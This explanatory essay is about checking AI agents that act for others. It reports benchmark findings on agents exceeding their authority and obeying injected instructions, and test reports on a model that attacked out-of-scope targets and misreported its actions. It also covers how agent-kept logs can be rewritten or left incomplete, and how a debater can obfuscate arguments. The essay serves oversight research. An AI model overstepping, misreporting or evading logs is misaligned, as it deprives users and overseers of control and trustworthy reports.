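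The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an AI agent overstepped. They turned these into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent. The pressure might come from a vague instruction, a forbidden shortcut that saves several steps, or a person without authority who makes an improper action sound reasonable. In 118 of the tasks, it comes from malicious text disguised as a legitimate instruction or approval. The test environment never blocks the forbidden action, but there is always an authorised way to finish the task. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who refuses improper proposals but does not warn the agent unprompted.

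Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks at low and high reasoning effort in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged the record of each run for task completion and violations. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on completion in all 100 and on violations in 97.

The agents committed a violation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both on OpenAI's harness. The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol committing violations in about 14% of runs on two harnesses and 18.9% on the third.

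A user who learns only that an agent finished its task learns almost nothing about whether it overstepped. Among the 6,327 completed runs, 19.1% contained a violation, and completion rates and violation rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The published figures imply that agents finished the task in about 92% of runs with a violation and about 92% of runs without one. An unfinished task was no better evidence of compliance. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps without finishing.

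Zhang and colleagues also compared violation rates under different conditions:

| Comparison | Violation rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Violation causes direct harm or does not (91 pairs of tasks) | 17.9% or 20.8% | 0.12 |
| Malicious text or ordinary pressure (87 pairs of tasks) | 17.6% or 23.5% | 0.002 |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | below 0.001 |

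More reasoning did not help overall. Raising reasoning effort from low to high changed results by between −5.9 and +5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and harness, and no change was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Many safety tests score only harmful consequences. If a user asks only for suggestions and the agent deletes some worthless promotional emails, such a test would rate the run as safe because nobody lost anything important. In AuthorizationBench, tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all violations. The violation rate was also higher under ordinary pressure than under malicious text, so testing only for attacks is not enough.

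Consulting the user looks promising, but the comparison does not show how much it would help. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and doing so was associated with fewer violations even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain. Asking may have prevented violations, or agents may have asked more often in runs where they were already being careful. The simulated user also answers every question immediately and never approves an action on the forbidden list, whereas real users may be busy, change their minds or grow tired of confirming things.

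Some benchmarks combine completion and compliance in one score. ST-WebAgentBench, a test of AI agents that operate websites, uses *completion under policy*, which gives credit for a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any applicable policy. The comparable score for AuthorizationBench is 74.6%, the share of runs that were complete and free of listed violations, compared with 92.2% for completion alone. A combined score is useful for choosing between agents, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails harmlessly from one that completes the task by committing a violation. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of tasks but had the highest rates of completion with a violation.

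The rate at which agents overstep in everyday use could be much lower than 19.2%, because every task derives from a case in which an agent overstepped and contains some pressure to do so again. On the other hand, AuthorizationBench detects only the violations on its list, so it would miss any other unauthorized action. The runs were also short, limited to five minutes and 35 turns.

Even with a list, some boundaries remain unclear. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of her past performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human and AI judges agreed about what the agent had done, but the human judge considered it a violation because the user had asked it to send only dates, while the AI judge accepted the additions as context.

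### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. The model also fell short in telling users accurately what it had done.

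Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off behind the decision. The model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Training an agent to push through obstacles can make it more useful, but some of the obstacles may be limits the user wants it to respect. These accounts rely on what OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* about its internal tests, so outsiders cannot judge how frequent or serious the failures were.

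The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a related problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye, that model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In some runs it recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, for example because it took the lack of an explicit prohibition as permission. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour.

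Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use further training to reward correct behaviour. The combination of faults is a particular problem for a principal who relies on the agent's own report, because an agent that exceeds its authority and also misreports its actions removes the evidence of the violation.

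### Whose instructions count

A principal checking an AI agent's compliance must first decide whose instructions to check it against. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties in five layers, from the top down: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tools and services they use. The user can ask for something that the deploying organisation prohibits. The agent also reads text returned by tools and services, which may include a stranger's email telling it to forward confidential files. Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction between influence and authority, a retrieved document may supply facts that properly affect what the agent does, but it cannot give the agent permission to do more.

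Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that agency law fits AI agents badly because it assumes one principal and one agent, while model trainers, hosting companies, software developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The user typically cannot see the developer's instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A model that does this because the developer told it to is following instructions but failing the user. They also report cases in which AI agents obeyed people with no authority over them. In one, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before following a stranger's request, but followed it anyway.

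Cheong and colleagues also object that the threat of liability cannot deter an AI agent, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Their objections are strongest against treating the AI system itself as the user's fiduciary. They do not rule out checking its actions against a particular person's instructions. If anything, such checks matter more when deterrence is weak. A user can still check whether the agent spent more than she allowed, even if the law has not settled which company should repay her.

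### Following a record from the mandate to the order

Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an AI agent should be traceable to a human, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems reliably meet all three conditions. To see what the record would have to contain, suppose a company asks an AI agent to order packaging from an approved supplier by Friday for no more than $5,000.

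The company first writes a *mandate*, a statement of the permitted actions, the spending limit and the expiry date in a form that a computer can check. It then signs the mandate digitally with a secret private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the signer read the mandate carefully, that the text captures what the company wanted, that the key hadn't been stolen, or that the agent kept to the mandate.

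The main agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, which will collect price quotes. It gives the sub-agent a credential that allows it to ask suppliers for quotes but not to place orders. Permissions should only ever narrow as work passes down the chain, which computer scientists call *attenuation*. If S₀ is the set of actions that the mandate permits, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets that remain after each handover, then each set must lie within the one before it:

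S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

Cryptographic credentials can prevent a sub-agent from giving a third agent a power that the sub-agent lacks. If the sub-agent tries to place an order without authority, the supplier's system can inspect the chain of delegation and refuse. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, explain why the access tokens that most websites use are poorly suited to this. OAuth 2.0, the common standard, fixes a token's contents when it is issued and was not designed for long chains of delegation. The Restatement places a comparable limit on delegation by human agents, who may appoint subagents only with authority to do so and remain responsible to the principal for what the subagents do.

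Narrowing permissions does not preserve the meaning of the instruction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations to describe the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. If the agents in a chain have wide zones of indifference, a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned all the way down. Suppose the company needs packaging that is safe for food, but the main agent tells the sub-agent only to find the cheapest boxes. The signatures will be valid and every action will fall within the permissions, but the boxes may not be safe for food. The paper proposes that agents learn to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or ask a human.

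When the main agent tries to place the order, a monitor compares the request with the mandate. Surapani and colleagues want systems to make this check at every *tool invocation*, which is each time an agent asks an outside system to do something, instead of giving the agent broad access at the start. The check should cover whose authority the agent is using, for which task and under what conditions. It should also confirm that the mandate is still in force, since the company may have withdrawn it after the agent began work. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, than on drafting an email. Checking a draft afterward may be enough, because the principal can still discard it.

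Each action then goes into a log. A common way to protect the log is to link its entries with a *cryptographic hash function* H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can, in practice, find two texts that produce the same string. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the log stores with it the value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text together. Each value depends on the one before it and so on every earlier entry. If someone alters the third entry of a 20-entry log, h₃ changes, and so does every value up to h₂₀. A company that received h₂₀ when the agent finished can recompute the chain later and detect the change.

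The sub-agent also signs an *attestation*, a statement that it asked three suppliers for quotes and received certain prices. The signature makes it harder for the sub-agent's operator to disown the statement later, but it does not prove that the statement is true. A quote signed by the supplier is better evidence of the price, because the supplier offered it.

The company can now check that the supplier is on the approved list, the price is no more than $5,000, and the order went out by Friday. It also traces the agent's credential back to the signed mandate, checks that the mandate was valid at the time, and recomputes the hashes. If every check passes, the recorded order was within the mandate, but the company still does not know whether the agent took other actions that were never logged.

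### Why it matters who keeps the log

Hash chains protect entries only after someone has written them. If an agent places a second, unauthorised order and doesn't log it, every hash in the log will still be correct. An agent that keeps the only copy can also delete the last few entries, or rewrite the whole log and compute new hashes. Sending each new hash to the principal or another outsider prevents later rewriting, but it doesn't reveal actions the agent never recorded. Omissions can also be accidental, caused by a crash or a badly designed logging tool.

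An agent-written log fails both of Schneider's conditions for a monitor, because the checker cannot be sure of receiving every step and the agent can interfere with what the checker sees. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) define an agent's success, policy compliance and important side effects as "verifiable" if someone can check them with evidence from outside the model's own account.

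The services an agent uses are a good source of such evidence. Zhu and Cai point out that a service that receives structured requests can authenticate the caller, check the request and record it. The packaging supplier's system will record the second order and the company's bank will record the payment, whether or not the agent mentions them. An agent without control over these systems cannot edit their logs, and the company can compare them with the agent's own logs to look for missing entries.

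Service logs have gaps as well. Each log covers only the requests that reached that service, so the company has to know which services to ask. It may not notice an order from an unknown supplier until the bill arrives. If several agents share one account, the company may not be able to tell from the log which of them acted. A supplier that secretly rewards the agent for placing orders has a reason to falsify its records. The company can reduce these risks by routing all the agent's requests through a gateway it controls, provided the agent has no other way to reach outside services.

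Such records could also help in the earlier supplier example. If supplier B's server logs show that the purchasing agent requested and received a quote, the company can rule out the possibility that she never looked for B. But a compliance check would still find nothing wrong, because her instruction allowed her to propose A.

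## Proofs that check the work without repeating it

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still give a wrong answer. The principal could check the answer by repeating the work, but one with the time and skill to do that has little reason to delegate. For some tasks, however, confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it.

### Freivalds' test

One such task is multiplying two *matrices*, which are rectangular tables of numbers. According to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016), Freivalds published a fast randomized test in 1977 that checks whether one matrix is the product of two others.

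Suppose a company asks an agent to multiply A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The agent returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so one entry is wrong. To test C, the company draws a random vector r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br), and compares this with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match. With the wrong C, two of the four possible vectors expose the error:

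| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The chance of missing an error is never more than 1/2, even if a single entry in a huge matrix is wrong. Suppose the wrong entry is in row i and column j. Take any two vectors that are identical except in position j, where one has a 0 and the other a 1. Switching between them changes the i-th entry of A(Br) − Cr by exactly the size of the error. That entry therefore cannot be zero for both vectors, so at least one of them exposes the mistake. If the company repeats the test k times with independent random vectors, then

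probability of accepting a wrong C ≤ 2⁻ᵏ,

which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

For matrices this small, the company might as well do the multiplication itself, but the test saves work on large ones. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Each run of the test takes three matrix-vector products, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains, which is about 3n² multiplications. With n = 1,000, the full product takes a billion multiplications, while 20 runs of the test take at most 60 million.

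*Maverick* (2026) uses the test to check language-model computations that a user has outsourced. It draws the entries of r from a large finite set of numbers, F, instead of just 0 and 1, which lowers the chance that a single run accepts a wrong product to at most 1/|F|. But the test doesn't help when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, because checking that product takes as much work as computing it.

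The company also has to keep r secret until the agent has delivered C. An agent who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column.

### Certifying algorithms

Freivalds' test needs nothing from the agent except the answer. For many other tasks, the agent has to supply a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets the principal confirm the answer without redoing the work. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns an answer y and a certificate w for every input x. A separate program, the *checker*, accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is correct for x. The user has to understand why w proves that y is correct, but not how the algorithm found y.

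Suppose a manager wants to divide her staff into two teams so that no two people who have fallen out are on the same team. If a program finds that this is possible, the certificate is the two lists of names. If it is impossible, the certificate can be a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has fallen out with the next. The manager would have to alternate between the teams as she went round the ring, and because the number is odd, the last person would end up on the same team as the first, with whom they have also fallen out. Every impossible case contains such a ring, but the manager can check the one she is given without knowing that theorem.

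*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how a bug led two programmers, Mehlhorn and Näher, to adopt this approach. In 1991, their LEDA software library gained a program that decided whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that the program had rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them days to find the bug. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check, and the LEDA program now supplies a proof when it answers no.

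A checker can have bugs too. LEDA included a checker for a program that pairs up as many people as possible, as a dating service might, but a published version of the checker did not test whether the program had put the same person in two pairs. Alkassar and colleagues therefore used other software to prove a corrected checker right. This is much easier than proving the algorithm right because the checker is short. Even when a checker rejects a result, the answer may be correct and only the certificate faulty.

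McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms and prove that any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers in a weak sense without becoming much slower. But that construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which a principal rarely has. For many problems, nobody has yet found a practical certificate.

### Proving that nothing better exists

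Suppose a company wants to maximise its profit, 3x + 2y, where x and y are the quantities it makes of two products. Its limits are x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0. An agent proposes x = 3 and y = 1. The company can easily check that this plan respects the limits and earns 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11, but it can't as easily tell whether another plan would earn more.

The agent can prove that none would by supplying two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Twice the first limit plus the second gives

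2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which is 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is the profit, so no permitted plan can earn more than 11. The company can check this with a little arithmetic, without knowing how the agent found the multipliers.

The same method works for any *linear programme*, a problem with a linear objective and linear limits. If the task is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the certificate is a list of multipliers u ≥ 0 for which Aᵀu ≥ c. For every permitted x,

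c·x ≤ u·(Ax) ≤ u·b.

Whenever a best plan exists, some choice of multipliers makes the upper limit u·b equal to that plan's value, a result known as strong duality. An agent who has found the best plan can therefore always prove that it is the best. An agent who offers x = 2 and y = 2, worth 10, cannot prove that this plan is the best, because no valid multipliers give a limit below 11.

One example is enough to show that an option is good, but showing that no option is better requires proving something about all of them. In a linear programme, the multipliers do this for infinitely many plans at once, but many other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. For example, an agent can prove that some route visits every city on a map exactly once by presenting it. If no such route exists, nobody knows a type of short proof that would work for every map, and most computer scientists doubt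 that one exists. Similarly, the company with the purchasing agent can check A's offer, but "no better supplier was available" is a claim about every supplier.

### Interactive proofs

A principal can sometimes check a claim about a vast number of cases by questioning the agent instead of asking for a certificate. In an *interactive proof*, the principal asks partly random questions, and each answer commits the agent to something the principal can test with the next question. An honest agent can always convince the principal of a true claim, and a dishonest one has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

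The *sum-check protocol*, on which many interactive proofs rely, shows how this works. Let g(a, b) = 2ab + 3a + b, and suppose the agent claims that the four values of g where a and b are each 0 or 1 add up to 10.

1. The agent adds the two cases for b but leaves a open, and sends the formula 8a + 1. The principal checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to 10.
2. The principal draws a random number for a, say 5. According to the formula, g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) should equal 41.
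3. The agent sends a formula for g(5, b), which is 11b + 15. The principal checks that 15 + 26 = 41.
4. The principal draws a random b, say 3. The formula gives 48, and the principal calculates g(5, 3) from the definition of g, which is also 48.

Suppose the agent had claimed that the sum was 12. The true first formula gives 10, so the agent would have had to send a false one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the principal draws from 1,000 numbers, the false formula agrees with the true one at the drawn number with probability at most 1/1,000. If they differ there, the agent has to send another false formula in the next round, where it has the same small chance of a match. If the formulas differ at the drawn number in both rounds, the principal's final calculation exposes the agent.

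The principal could add up four values directly, but 20 variables give over a million. The agent still has to add them all, while the principal needs only 20 rounds and one calculation of g. The same method can help check a claim that no better option exists. If the principal can write a formula that equals 1 for each option better than the agent's and 0 for every other option, the claim is that the formula's values add up to 0.

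Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 conference paper, made interactive proofs practical for more ordinary delegated work. For example, they wanted a research project to be able to check calculations done by volunteers' computers without redoing them. Their protocol keeps the agent's work manageable, whereas earlier ones required an unrealistic amount even from an honest agent. The principal's time grows only slightly faster than the length of the input, provided the computation has low *depth*. Depth is the number of steps that must follow one another even with unlimited parallel processing. The protocol starts from a claim about the final step and reduces it, layer by layer, to a claim about the input, which the principal can check. It protects the principal even against a cheating agent with unlimited computing power.

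### When the work depends on human judgement

These proofs require an exact mathematical description of the computation, which is a problem when part of the work depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract, where a person has to judge whether each passage is right. Computer scientists represent the person as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions without letting anyone inspect how it works.

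No interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle, a result that Chen and colleagues credit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If one wrong answer from the oracle could change the final result, the principal has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a false result would require more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, checking 300 randomly chosen answers catches it about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The principal must also confirm that the agent asked the oracle the right questions and combined the answers correctly, so the protocols do more than sample answers.

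*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work required with a technique that works on AI agents but not on people. The principal saves a copy of the agent's state, asks a question, restores the copy and asks another. The agent cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. The guarantee fails if the agent can keep notes somewhere that the principal doesn't reset.

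In a small experiment with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the principal typically consulted the program about 76 times to check a computation. Repeating the largest computation would have taken about 67 million consultations. After a one-off preparation, checking was faster than repeating the work only for computations with more than about seven million consultations.

Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works if people make different mistakes, but not if they share a bias. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that human judgement is systematically flawed for some tasks. Asking more people to judge those tasks would mostly repeat the same error.

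### Rival agents and debate

Another approach, called *refereed delegation*, is to give the same job to two agents and let each expose the other's mistakes. If two agents run the same million-step program and report different results, the principal asks what each had after half a million steps. If they agree there, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. By halving the range again with each question, the principal finds the first step on which they differ after about 20 questions, then carries out that step to see who is right. As long as at least one agent is honest, the principal gets the correct answer without knowing which one to trust. If both give the same wrong answer, because they colluded or share a bug, the principal accepts it. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) reports a prototype for Windows programs that ran efficiently on commercial cloud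 servers.

*AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, extends the idea to arguments that people have to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an AI system that submits a large software change. A second AI system objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing its steps, and the second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as the first assumed. The dispute narrows to which version of the library is in use, which a human judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

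Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes the debaters are equally capable and that one of them argues for the truth. This is plausible if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is not always the case. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, so that its opponent knows one must be false but cannot tell which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

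Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this problem. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover cannot show that any estimate is wrong, so the estimator wins. Some correct arguments lose too, because an honest prover is sure to win only if small changes in the estimates would not overturn its argument. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors.

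*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that lets the opponent reject an argument if too few errors in the evidence would reverse its conclusion. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and an AI system reports that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the system is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a false report. If the system had reported only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the opponent win by pointing this out.

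The debate may need several levels, because whether a paper supports the claim may depend on further evidence. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, a debate exposes a false claim at least 1 time in 64, so 300 debates would expose it about 99% of the time. Examining all the claims at the bottom level could take 99³, or 970,299, checks. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than in the 2025 protocol. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without some knowledge of how people reach judgements.

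The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several experiments were more accurate when two AI systems argued for opposite answers than when they heard from a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. When people questioned a single adviser, many of their mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

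Bowkis and colleagues see a problem that better debate rules have not solved. A debate might confirm that each of several studies is sound as far as it goes and still not settle how much they prove together. Suppose three studies each conclude that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, but if the studies share an assumption that may be mistaken, that chance could be as high as 10%.

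### What the proof takes for granted

All of these proofs depend on a precise specification of what counts as a right answer and on inputs that both sides accept. Suppose the agent in the production example wrote the second limit as x ≤ 3 when the company could make up to 4 units of the first product. The best plan would then be x = 4 and y = 0, worth 12. The agent's proof that no plan is worth more than 11 would be valid for the limit it wrote, but not for the company's real limit.

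Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the input comes from an outside source or from the principal. In practice, the agent often gathers the input as part of the job. A proof that A is the best option on a list supplied by the agent does not rule out a better option that the agent left off. If the list contains only A, the proof is trivial. Signed quotes from the suppliers on the list would not show whether the list is complete.

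Specifying the goal can be just as difficult. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that principals can delegate mathematical proofs and formally checked software without trusting the agent, but that open-ended research requires trusted agents or expensive supervision. A company that asks for "a reliable supplier" could receive a correct proof about delivery times when it actually wanted a supplier that would still be in business next year.

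### Is checking usually easier than doing?

How far such proofs can extend depends partly on whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), disagrees with Paul Christiano about this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. By Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, so delegation can work even for problems as hard as alignment research.

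Christiano's position is strongest as a claim about how much work checking takes. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues, roughly, that many tasks can be delegated so that evaluating the result takes less work than producing something equally good. A principal can choose tasks that are easy to check and divide larger jobs into checkable pieces. The modern economy seems to support this, because people constantly rely on work they could not do themselves. In the discussion under *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), Jonathan Paulson points out that no individual could design every part of an iPhone. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, adds that the Apollo 11 mission was hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and returned. Similarly, a conventional trial could show that a new vaccine worked.

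Wentworth replies that buyers often fail to notice flaws in what they buy. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his fridge or keyboard, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He could not write down a test for whether a fridge is the best one for him, and even a mathematical proof would not help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. Stating exactly what a contractor's software should do can take as much work as writing it. He believes most successful outsourcing works because the client could have done the job, the product is a standard one that other experts can judge, or the job only had to look successful to non-experts.

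Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to build an app, and it turned out slow and buggy. Simon Fischer objects that the uncle didn't need to know how to code to notice that. Wentworth agrees, but says the uncle would have needed that knowledge to pick a competent developer. A principal who can only recognise bad work after paying for it may run out of money before finding a good agent.

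Many of the two sides' examples concern different kinds of claims. The moon landing and the vaccine trial show that something works, which is fairly easy to check. Judging Wentworth's fridge requires knowing whether something better was available, and judging the security of the contractor's software requires knowing that no attack would succeed, so both require a claim about all the possibilities. Christiano's view therefore seems right for tasks where a working result is enough, and Wentworth's for tasks where undetected flaws or missed alternatives matter a great deal. Some of Wentworth's other examples are cases of missing information. If 100 people each build one part of an expensive product and it fails, a worker may never learn whether her part was to blame.

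AI agents may cause more trouble, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because developers often train them to produce work that people approve of. The mistakes that remain therefore tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. In most fields, later work or a visible failure eventually exposes such mistakes, but they worry that in alignment research the failure could be the release of a dangerous system. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, because the better they understand the work, the more of it they can check and therefore delegate.

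## Why a single choice cannot show loyalty when the options are hidden

Suppose a complete log shows that the purchasing agent broke no instruction, and a signed quote confirms that supplier A's offer is real. The company may still want to know whether she puts its interests ahead of her own. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, using a standard method called *revealed preference*. If someone chose x when y was available, economists conclude that she prefers x to y.

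Choosing x when y is available shows that a person prefers x to y only if she considered y, as Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention*. Someone using a search engine may pick x from the first page of results without seeing y on the second, even though she would have liked y better.

### Every ranking fits

Let S be the set of available options and Γ(S) the set the agent considers, which contains at least one member of S. The agent ranks the options from best to worst and takes the highest-ranked one in Γ(S). The principal sees only that the agent took option A.

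If Γ(S) = {A}, the agent takes A under any ranking, even one that puts A last, because A is the highest-ranked option she considered. Her choice of A therefore doesn't rule out any ranking.

Watching more choices doesn't help by itself, because the agent may have considered only the chosen option each time. Masatlioglu and colleagues credit Hausman with the general result that, without some assumption about attention, any pattern of choices fits any preferences.

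The company is worse off than an economist who at least knows S, because it doesn't know whether supplier B was available. In the three histories behind the proposal of A, the agent's ranking could have been:

| History | Available | Considered | Rankings that lead to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B did not exist | A | A | A above B, or B above A |
| B existed and she never looked | A, B | A | A above B, or B above A |
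| She found B and hid it | A, B | A, B | A above B only |

If B did not exist, an agent devoted to the company would propose A, and so would an agent who would have hidden B. Neither passed over a better option she had considered, so both meet the definition of loyalty on this occasion. But the company would want to know which one it employs before giving her another task.

Even proof that she considered both suppliers would show only that she ranked A above B, not whether she did so for her own benefit or because she believed A was better for the company. An honest mistake is hard to believe when the contracts are worth 10 and 100, but it would be quite plausible if they were worth 95 and 100.

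### What removing an option can reveal

Choice theorists can recover part of the ranking if they assume something about how attention works. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the agent hadn't noticed leaves her attention unchanged:

Γ(S \ {x}) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Here S \ {x} means S without x. A pattern of attention with this property is called an *attention filter*. The assumption is reasonable for an agent who has never heard of B, since she won't notice if B goes out of business. It also suits an agent who weighs the effort of looking at each option against the likely benefit. If she considers only two of four suppliers and one of the others closes, she has no reason to start considering the remaining one, because she could have considered it before. Many rules of thumb work this way too, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers or the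 first page of search results.

Suppose there is also a supplier C. The agent chooses A when A, B and C are available, but chooses C when B is removed. If she had not noticed B, removing it would not have changed the options she considered, and she would have chosen A again. So she must have noticed B, and since she chose A over it, she ranks A above B.

B's disappearance could make an agent switch from A to C, for example, by changing which suppliers she sees. *Revealed Attention* gives a similar example of a shopper who visits only the bike shop with the largest range. Suppose A and B exhibit at one trade fair and C at another that is closer to the agent's office. She goes to the fair with more suppliers, or to the closer one if they have the same number. When all three exhibit, she sees A and B and picks A. If B withdraws, each fair has one supplier, so she goes to the closer one and finds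 only C.

The two choices don't show how she ranks A against C. She may prefer C and have missed it the first time, or prefer A and have missed it the second time.

The inference about B also depends heavily on the assumption. Masatlioglu and colleagues note an exception when the set of available options is itself informative. B's withdrawal might make the agent suspect trouble in the industry and look at suppliers she had ignored. She could then switch from A to C without having noticed B.

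Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) describe a rival model, called limited consideration, in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*. It assumes that an agent who notices an option in a large set would also notice it in a smaller one, as a shopper might on a less crowded shelf. Under this model, the same two choices lead to a different conclusion. The agent chose A from the larger set, so she must have noticed A in the smaller set too, where she chose C. She therefore ranks C above A, and the company learns nothing about B from these choices. Because the two choices fit both models, a company that wants to know whether its agent passed over B would have to decide which model describes her attention.

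With only two suppliers, removing B can't reveal anything, because the agent must then choose A whether or not she had noticed B.

### How little limited data reveal

These methods work best when an analyst knows what the agent would choose from every possible set of options. With ten options, that means 1,013 sets, as de Clippel and Rozen (2021) point out in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*. Outside the laboratory, the analyst usually observes far fewer choices and has no control over which options people face.

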